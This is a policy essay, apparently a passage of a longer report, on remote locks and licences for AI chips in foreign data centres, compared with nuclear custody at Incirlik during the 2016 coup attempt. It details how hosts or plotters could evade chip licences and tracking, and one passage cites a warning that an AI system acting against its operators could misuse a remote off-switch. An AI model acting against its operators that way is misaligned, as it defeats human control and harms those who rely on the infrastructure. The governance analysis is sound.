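With multi-party signing, the developer describes a planned job to the key-holders, each decides whether to approve it, and the chips check the signatures before they start. The key-holders could block one large training run and still let ordinary work continue on the same chips. They could not stop a job they had already signed, unless the designers had built in further checks during the job. Approvals have to reach the site before each new job, so this method depends more on communications than a 90-day licence does.

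Petrie and colleagues mention systems in which a job needs a signature from any one of several governments, from a majority, or from all of them. Suppose there are five governments, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or failing to answer. If all five must sign, about 77% of jobs go ahead (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If three are enough, more than 99% do. Requiring every signature also gives each government a veto, and Sastry and colleagues worried that this could concentrate power even though the aim was to spread it.

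Signatories would also need to know enough about a job to judge it, and developers may consider those details secret. Sastry and colleagues hoped that cryptographic proofs could confirm particular facts about a job without revealing the rest. Ansari found no prototype of multi-party signing for AI chips and rated it speculative. Nobody has settled who would keep the keys, how to choose the signatories or what the chips should do when a signatory does not respond.

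### Checks on where a chip is

A location check uses the time that a message takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its answer with a key unique to it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at a distance *d* of

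*d* ≤ 150 × *t* kilometres

If a signal takes ten milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. It is usually much closer, because signals travel more slowly in cables than light does in a vacuum and rarely take a direct route. Measurements from several servers narrow the area down, typically to a country. A server next to the data centre could locate the chip much more precisely, but it would depend on the same host for its power and safety.

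The location check only provides information unless the designers connect it to a lock. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would enter a restricted mode if they could not confirm they were in a permitted place. Such a lock would work against smuggling, but not against a change of control at a site where the chips had not moved. It also needs a connection whenever a check is due, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how it could work in data centres kept off the internet for security.

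Location checking is the most advanced of the hardware methods. Ansari rates software-based checks as near-term and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run a network of several dozen servers for several years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Google tracks its own AI chips in a similar way across its data centres. Locks that respond to a failed location check are still proposals.

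### Operators, updates and spare parts

The simplest way to control chips abroad is to run the data centre. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account, reduce the number of chips it may use or refuse to run a particular model. Ansari rates these controls as deployable now, and cloud companies use them routinely. They can take effect within minutes if the company has a connection to the site or loyal staff inside it.

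But an account is only a rule in the operator's software. If other people take over the building and the machines, nothing in the chips stops them from using the machines, so operator control protects the site only while the operator is in charge. It also leaves decisions about access to a company that earns money from granting it. Sastry and colleagues would therefore have regulators make those decisions and the company carry them out.

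Required updates could give the key-holder longer-lasting control. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless its owner installed new firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would in effect be another expiring licence. The key-holder could shorten the interval if relations worsened, but the instruction would presumably have to reach the chips first.

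Withholding spare parts works without any connection to the site, but slowly. At an invented failure rate of 5% a year, a site would still have about 86% of its chips after three years without replacements. A closer precedent is the Match Act, a bill that Eastland reports on in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Under the bill, foreign makers of chipmaking machines would need American permission to service restricted machines. An earlier version would have banned the servicing. None of the sources cited here describes a similar rule for AI chips already in use abroad.

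| Method | What the key-holder can stop | What it cannot stop | Connection needed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Use after the allowance runs out | Use before then | Occasional | Proposed for AI chips; Intel sells licences for processor features |
| Several signatures | New jobs without approval | Jobs already approved | Before each job | Proposed, no prototype |
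| Location check | Use in the wrong place, if the chip has a lock | Use by new people in the right place | At each check | Tracking exists; locks are proposed |
| Foreign operator | Customers' access | Use by anyone who takes over the machines | Yes, or staff on site | In routine use |
| Compulsory updates | Use after the deadline | Use before then | Occasional | Proposed |
| Spare parts | Repairs | Use of chips that still work | None | Possible through export rules; no AI chip example found |

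### Protecting the lock from its owner

Every lock in the table that sits inside a chip has the same problem as the bombs at Incirlik, because the people around it may be opponents. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check licences, limit the size of a training run or confirm facts about a job. The enclosure would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it, and could also disable the chip permanently. Such an enclosure is close to the self-destroying weapon that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had in mind in 1962.

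Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions might be less secure and expect strong physical protection to take several years. Existing chips have some of the necessary parts. The H100 has secret keys built in at the factory and can prove to an outsider what software it is running, though Ansari reports that this feature did not yet work across the many chips a large training run needs.

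Ansari argues that the lock can be breakable, as long as defeating it would cost companies and criminal groups more than obeying it, and a state that defeated it would at least leave traces that inspectors could find. That standard is sensible for a treaty, whose members want to be seen to comply, but less suitable for a site in an unstable country. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish opponents who fear discovery from those who do not care about it, and a government that had openly seized a data centre would be among the latter. Jeffrey Lewis's objection to the vaults at Incirlik applies here too.

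Petrie and colleagues briefly consider a host that turns hostile. They suggest that export rules could require tamper protection as a precaution against an "untrusted jurisdiction seizing chips", but they do not discuss how such a seizure might happen.

### Sites abroad and the rules on them

The large Gulf campuses are the best-known sites where American companies plan to run AI chips abroad. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42, OpenAI, Oracle and other partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. If they have kept to that plan, control is split much as it was at Incirlik. The Emirati side controls the land and electricity, as Turkey did, while the American companies control the accounts used to run the chips, as US forces controlled the weapons. None of the sources cited here gives the terms of the export licences and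 contracts, which would show what happens to the chips if the American operators have to leave.

A second arrangement covers many smaller sites. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips in different data centres and can show which country the chips are in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). About a year later, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Eastland reports that it can track processors for US government audits, but mentions no ability to shut them down.

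American law is moving in the same direction. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips being smuggled to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, but that version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the same version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic inspections would meet this requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that these inspections should be unannounced, as they are at nuclear sites.

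By 11 November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In December congressional leaders agreed to keep it in the final bill, Eastland reports, but both chambers still had to pass that bill. If passed, the act would only help the government find chips, not disable them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored it, told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter law in 2027. Advanced chips would need an operating licence, and each would have to verify it before connecting (Infobae). Of the American bills described here, this one comes closest to putting chips abroad under foreign keys.

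Export controls mostly apply before a chip leaves the United States. On 17 November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had been using AI chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congress was also considering rules on Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. The Biden administration had issued an earlier framework in January 2025 that would have set security conditions for large data centres in countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

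American control of chips abroad therefore now depends on operators, contracts and the threat of legal penalties. Location tracking is spreading, but none of these sources describes a large site whose chips stop working when a foreign licence expires.

### Objections and replies

Host governments have reason to dislike such locks, although the sources cited here mostly give researchers' accounts of their concerns. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote shut-off is political, because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over other countries' infrastructure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

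Petrie and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Rules could require approval from several major states, so that no single government could use them for its own ends. Anyone would be able to inspect the design. Chips could also have a permanent set of minimum permissions, which would let small clusters and approved jobs keep running without a licence. Alternatively, the system could only verify claims, with no power to stop anything.

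These answers would make the locks more acceptable, but each would weaken the key-holder's control. If several states have to agree before a chip loses its licence, Washington cannot cut off a site on its own. If approved models can always run, a hostile group that took over the site could keep using them. Petrie and colleagues also warn that mistakes in the minimum rights would be hard to correct later, because owners could not easily be made to accept a change. The host and the key-holder would have to negotiate a power to deny use of the chips that both could accept.

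A remote off-switch could also be misused. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, could use one to disable important infrastructure. They would limit such controls to cases where the possible harm is extremely high. Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This separation protects the chips from permanent damage, but an attacker who interfered with the licences could still cause a long interruption.

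Chip makers have mainly objected on practical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later decision to require foreign customers to use tracking software supports Foster's account, at least for location checks. It is weak evidence that licences are feasible, because they require much more of the hardware.

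The companies also worry about sales. O'Gara and colleagues reply that reliable controls could open markets, since Washington might allow exports that it would otherwise block. But a host that can buy equally good chips without a foreign key has little reason to accept one. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can push a rival to develop its own chips faster, and locks could have the same effect. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay as concentrated as it is now for roughly as long as the strongest locks would take to develop and deploy.

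## What the events of July 2016 would do to a foreign-keyed data centre

Suppose a country accepted AI chips that run only with a licence issued by a company abroad. It has one 100-megawatt data centre, on its own land and electricity grid. At 22:00 one Friday, part of the army tries to overthrow the government. By 06:00 the attempt has failed. During the night the government takes the steps that Turkey took at Incirlik, cutting the power, closing the gates and arresting staff. It also takes control of the cables that link the site to the outside world, which none of the accounts of July 2016 describes Turkey doing to the Americans.

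The data centre and the coup in this scenario are invented, and so are any figures about them without a named source. The conclusions about the data centre are inferences.

The site is not unusually large. The first part of the Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi, due to start running in 2026, is twice its size, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so this one would cost at least $5 billion. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site has about 70,000 chips.

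| Measure | What the host can still do | What the key-holder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Restore the supply when it likes, but not use the chips in the meantime | Refuse licences, which makes no difference to chips without power |
| Gates closed | Enter the site and use the chips while the licences last | Refuse licences and suspend accounts, but not send in fuel, parts or engineers |
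| Staff arrested or vetted | Run the site with its own technicians, if it has any | Refuse licences and lock the accounts of anyone under arrest |
| Outside cables cut | Use the chips from inside the building until the licences expire | Wait for the licences to expire |

### Cutting the power

The guards at Incirlik needed electricity for their sensors and lights, but the B61 bombs and their locks would still work in a power cut. AI chips stop working without power. If the government cuts the supply at 23:00, plotters inside the building lose the use of the chips, but so do the government, the site's customers and the key-holder.

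The host and the key-holder can therefore each shut the site down without the other's cooperation, so in the long run it works only while both allow it. In the short run, whoever holds the building can run the chips without the key-holder's permission until the licence expires.

Generators would postpone the shutdown. At the rule-of-thumb rate used above for Incirlik, a load of 100 megawatts burns about 7,000 gallons of diesel an hour, so the 5,500 gallons the C-5M brought would last about 47 minutes. Running from 23:00 to 06:00 would take 49,000 gallons, which the site might well have in its tanks. A six-day cut like the one at Incirlik would take about a million gallons, or more than 110 road tankers carrying 9,000 gallons each, and all of them would have to pass through gates the host controls.

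The Americans could have saved fuel by powering only what the guards needed. In a data centre the chips use most of the power, so saving fuel means giving up the work the site exists to do. At one megawatt, the 49,000 gallons would last 29 days and keep the doors, alarms and communications working, but the chips would be idle.

The host may be able to stop the generators too. When unidentified objects hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and started a fire, emergency crews reportedly switched off the site's power and its generators (Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*). According to Tom's Hardware, the operator then needed permission to restore the power safely. The crews were fighting a fire, but a government that wanted to close a site could use the same access and cite safety as the reason. At Incirlik,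 the Americans controlled their own generators, and Turkey did not interfere with them.

### Gates, staff and cables

Closing the gates for one night would hardly matter. Chips can run for hours with nobody near them, and a few failures among 70,000 would make little difference. The closure would become a problem when the site needed fuel or a cooling pump broke. Closing the airspace would matter even less, since nobody flies in diesel for a site this large.

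Arrests at a data centre could do more harm than they did at Incirlik. None of the absent Turkish workers there could have opened a vault, but a local technician at a data centre may have an administrator's password. If police or plotters force him to hand it over, they can run their own programs on the chips until the licences expire, and they may be able to read the models and data already on the machines. The key-holder could suspend his account if it heard about the arrest and still had a connection.

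The site's manager might also side with the plotters, as Van did, and could tell the key-holder at midnight that everything was normal. Even the Pentagon had trouble reaching its contacts during the coup attempt, and a licensing company would probably have fewer contacts. The company would need a way to check on the site without relying on the manager.

Cutting the cables would lock out customers in other countries immediately, whether or not their licences were valid. People inside the building could keep using the chips. The key-holder could no longer see what they were doing, though it might be able to tell whether the chips were running. Ansari mentions that infrared imaging can detect undeclared data centres by their heat, and the same method should show whether a known one had gone cold. A satellite dish on the roof would give the key-holder a second connection, but soldiers in the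 building could unplug it.

### Licences in a one-night coup

Suppose the key-holder stops issuing licences at midnight. If each licence lasts 30 days and all the chips renew on the same date, the chance that the licences expire before 06:00 is 6 hours out of 720, or under 1%. On average they would have 15 days left, so the chips would stop working about two weeks after the coup had ended, and the shutdown would harm the government that defeated it.

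With one-hour licences, every chip would stop by 01:00. But the key-holder would have to issue about 1.7 million licences a day, one per chip per hour, and the site would need a constant connection. If a digger accidentally cut the cable, $5 billion worth of equipment would stop within an hour.

The key-holder could try to avoid this by renewing licences early. Let each licence last *L* hours, and let the key-holder send a new one every *R* hours. If the renewals stop, a chip keeps working for a time *T*, where

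*L* − *R* ≤ *T* ≤ *L*

With 24-hour licences renewed every hour, the site could keep running for at least 23 hours after a cable broke. Plotters in the building could also keep using the chips for at least 23 hours after a refusal to renew, which is longer than the whole coup lasted. A chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken cable, because in both cases no new licence arrives. Whatever the values of *L* and *R*, an intruder can therefore keep using the chips for as long as the site can tolerate an outage.

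Adding a separate stop order wouldn't solve the problem either. If the chips had long licences and also obeyed a stop order, plotters would have a good reason to cut the cable before the order came. With hourly licences they would have a reason to keep the cable intact, because the chips would stop working once their licences expired. Hourly licences would also discourage the host from cutting the link if it wanted to use the site itself, but not if it only wanted to shut foreigners out.

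How long a licence should last depends on what the key-holder fears. Suppose each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. In one eight-hour night, the site could do about 8 × 10²³ operations. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The site could do about 8% of that in the night and would reach the threshold in about four days. A 30-day licence would allow about seven times the threshold. A key-holder that mainly wanted to stop someone from training a powerful new model could therefore use licences lasting a few days.

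Running an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one. If the site already holds a capable model, plotters could start using it within minutes, and only very short licences would expire soon enough to interrupt them. But officers trying to seize a capital overnight may have as little use for AI chips as the Turkish plotters had for the bombs.

The chips may matter more to the government. The Straits Times reports that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first phase of the Abu Dhabi project will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced AI models. If the government in the invented case relied on its own site in this way, a key-holder that stopped the chips at 01:00 could disrupt the police and ministries resisting the coup. If it kept renewing the licences, it would serve whoever held the building. The Americans at Incirlik never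 faced this choice, because neither side asked them for the codes. A key-holder with hourly licences would have to choose every hour, while it was still unclear who was winning.

### How far the comparison with bombs holds

In a foreign-keyed data centre, as at Incirlik, the host controls the ground and the power supply, but a foreign party must authorise use. The lock only delays unauthorised use, and a friendly host can become divided or hostile overnight. But chips differ from bombs in ways that change which side has the advantage.

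The host uses the chips every day, or at least earns money from them. By refusing a licence, the key-holder could therefore stop services that people in the host country use, which would give it a bargaining tool that Washington lacked in 2016. The host's own threat to close the site would be less believable for the same reason. Both effects would be weaker if nearly all the customers were foreign, because the host would then lose only rent and taxes when the chips stopped.

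Thieves could copy a data centre's models and data, which they couldn't do with a bomb. Sastry and colleagues argue for controlling chips partly because hardware, unlike a trained model, is not easy to share. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Over an ordinary office connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes and then run it on chips that need no licence. Because the lock protects the chips' computing power but not the model, the model's owner would have to encrypt it with a key that the people in the building couldn't reach, or keep the model in another country.

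Copying also helps the owner, who can keep a second copy somewhere safe. But the owner of a stolen model may never find out about the theft, because they still have the model, whereas a stolen bomb would be missing from the stockpile.

Chips are easier to replace than nuclear weapons, although this depends on who is buying. The key-holder's government could allow the manufacturer to sell replacements to the same customer at another site. A host under export controls could not count on being able to buy them. Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the Russian internet company Yandex runs its supercomputers on American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. Export controls make a foreign key enforceable, but by making chips hard to replace, they would also make the locked chips more tempting to seize.

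The American guards at Incirlik would have defended the vaults by force, but nobody would do the same for the data centre. Data centres have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but these are meant to keep out intruders, as WTOP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out. The guards probably live locally, and they would have to open the door to their own country's police.

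No force would come to recover the chips, as one would have come for a stolen bomb, so the lock would have to hold until they were no longer worth unlocking, which could take several years. Ansari describes a cheap design that would reuse performance counters already in Nvidia's H100 chips, but rates it the weakest against a determined opponent because those counters are accessible through the chip's firmware. The design might be enough to restrain a customer who wants to stay within the law, but not a government that has taken over the site.

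Losing the data centre would not risk a nuclear explosion, so the key-holder can accept a higher chance of losing it than any president could accept for the bombs, and a weaker lock may be good enough. But deterrence would also be weaker, because seizing a data centre, perhaps by court order and without violence, would more likely lead to sanctions and lawsuits than to war.

Some writers would object that this underrates the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) places AI alongside nuclear, chemical and biological technologies and argues that states should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile governments. The concern is what very capable models could help people do, so the danger depends on which models someone runs at the site, whereas a B61 was equally destructive wherever it was. A data centre that handles bank payments and one that holds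 a model able to help design a biological weapon might have identical chips and need very different protection.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the Emirates run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A drone that landed nearby damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* in Tom's Hardware.

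Cloud companies protect customers by spreading machines over several places. AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres that can take over from one another. But according to WTOP, the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, so a single campaign can reach all of them. The strikes put two of the three Emirati zones out of action at once. The Bahrain region lost a second zone in April and went completely offline.

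In September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers avoided the loss. After the March attack, AWS began advising those in Bahrain to move, and most did so before the April attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. More than six months after the first strikes, over 130 services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and AWS had restored five in each place, according to Hindustan Times.

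Ukraine did something similar to Russia in October, when its drones hit three of Yandex's six Russian data centres in less than a week and shut two of them down completely, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). One of them, at Sasovo, reportedly housed two of the company's three AI-training supercomputers.

These attacks are good evidence that data centres are easy to hit and slow to repair. They also show that neither a lock nor a guard can stop a drone. AI sites may be more exposed than the AWS ones because they are usually much larger. But the attackers were foreign enemies who wanted to damage the buildings. Nobody in the Gulf tried to take over the chips, and none of these accounts mentions a foreign licence. The attacks therefore provide little evidence about how a lock would perform in a coup.

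An enemy can also put pressure on the host. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments in the region to give AI companies that helped Iran's enemies "no finance, equity, land, and energy", or face Iranian enforcement (EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026)). The host state provides the land and energy, so a frightened government could close a site even if no drone reached it, and the key-holder could not stop it. There is no sign that any Gulf government has done this. Construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects has generally continued, although insurance costs have risen sharply.

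Foreign keys might make a site look more like a military target. The Iranian news agency Mehr argues in *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* that a data centre serving both economic and military aims no longer has the immunity of a civilian facility. Mehr has an interest in justifying Iran's strikes, but if Washington could decide which jobs ran on chips in Abu Dhabi, it would be harder to argue that the site was purely an Emirati business.

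### Siting, licences, staff and evacuation

Each interpretation of Incirlik suggests a different way to build such a site. The advice in this table is inferred from the arguments about the bombs, and none of the people who made those arguments has given that advice.

| Choice | If American custody worked | If the bombs should have left | If Turkey held the stronger hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siting | Any host that would fear the consequences of a seizure | Stable countries only | Several host countries, so that no single closure does much damage |
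| Licence length | As short as the connection allows | An hour, if the site has to exist at all | Long enough to reassure the host, which can cut the power anyway |
| Local staff | Foreigners run the generators and hold the passwords | Very few people, with most work done from abroad | Mostly local, with trained replacements elsewhere |
| Evacuation | Erase the chips' secret keys and rely on the lock | Move models and data at the first warning | Agree the terms with the host before building |

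Building only in stable countries is the safest choice, but it gives up the Gulf's attractions, which Aaron Bartnick, a former White House technology official, described to the *Wall Street Journal* as abundant capital, cheap energy and easy construction. Cloud companies also like to be near their customers. OpenAI may already be hesitating, since the newspaper reported in September that the company had still not signed a lease in Abu Dhabi, though OpenAI said it was making good progress there.

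The Emirates may replace the planned ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with a network of data centres around the country, some of them underground, according to people who spoke to Reuters. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Dispersal would help against drones but would do much less in a coup, because all the sites would still be under one government and probably share one grid. Spreading the sites across several countries would help with both problems, but it would also separate chips that need to be close together for the largest training runs.

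Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting AI infrastructure far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But a remote site is easy for an army to surround, and its staff have further to travel. Building beside an allied military base might discourage a takeover but would also attract missiles. The first Abu Dhabi site is close to Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked.

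A licence of about three days, renewed daily, would be a sensible compromise. The chips would keep working for two to three days after the key-holder stopped renewing it. They would therefore keep running through a one-night coup, so the key-holder would not have to choose a side during the night, and an accidental cable cut would rarely stop them. Someone who held the building for longer would lose the use of the chips before finishing a training run of 10²⁵ operations. However, plotters could run existing models throughout those two or three days. If the site held a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands for even one night, this licence would be too long, and it would be better to keep the model elsewhere.

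Foreign staff could manage the passwords and generators without fearing for relatives in the host country, but they would cost more, and in a crisis they could become hostages or need rescuing. Running the site from abroad avoids those risks but makes it depend on the cables. Local staff are cheaper and more acceptable to the host, though a government that vets them for a week, as Turkey did, could leave the site without enough people to repair it. Requiring two people in different countries to approve sensitive commands would stop a single arrested technician from handing over full access, but it would also slow repairs on ordinary days.

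Evacuating the chips is unrealistic. An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so the servers holding 70,000 chips would weigh more than 1,100 tonnes, about 70 times as much as the bombs at Incirlik, and technicians would first have to disconnect thousands of them. The owner could send data out over the cables, but large collections would take too long. At 100 gigabits a second, a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) takes about 22 hours to transfer, nearly three times the length of the coup. The owner would have to keep up-to-date copies abroad beforehand and pay for the extra storage.

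Erasing the keys inside the chips would be much faster, and a tamper-proof enclosure could do it automatically. The erasure would disable $5 billion of equipment, at least until someone installed new keys, and a government that had just survived a coup might regard it as an attack.

The host can obstruct even an evacuation of data. According to Hindustan Times, the Emirates normally has strict rules about keeping domestic companies' data in the country, and it allowed some organisations to move theirs abroad only after the strikes. Those organisations had months to relocate. In a one-night coup there might be no official to give permission, so the contract would need to grant it from the start. The host would then have to accept that copies of its companies' data were in another country, within reach of that country's courts.
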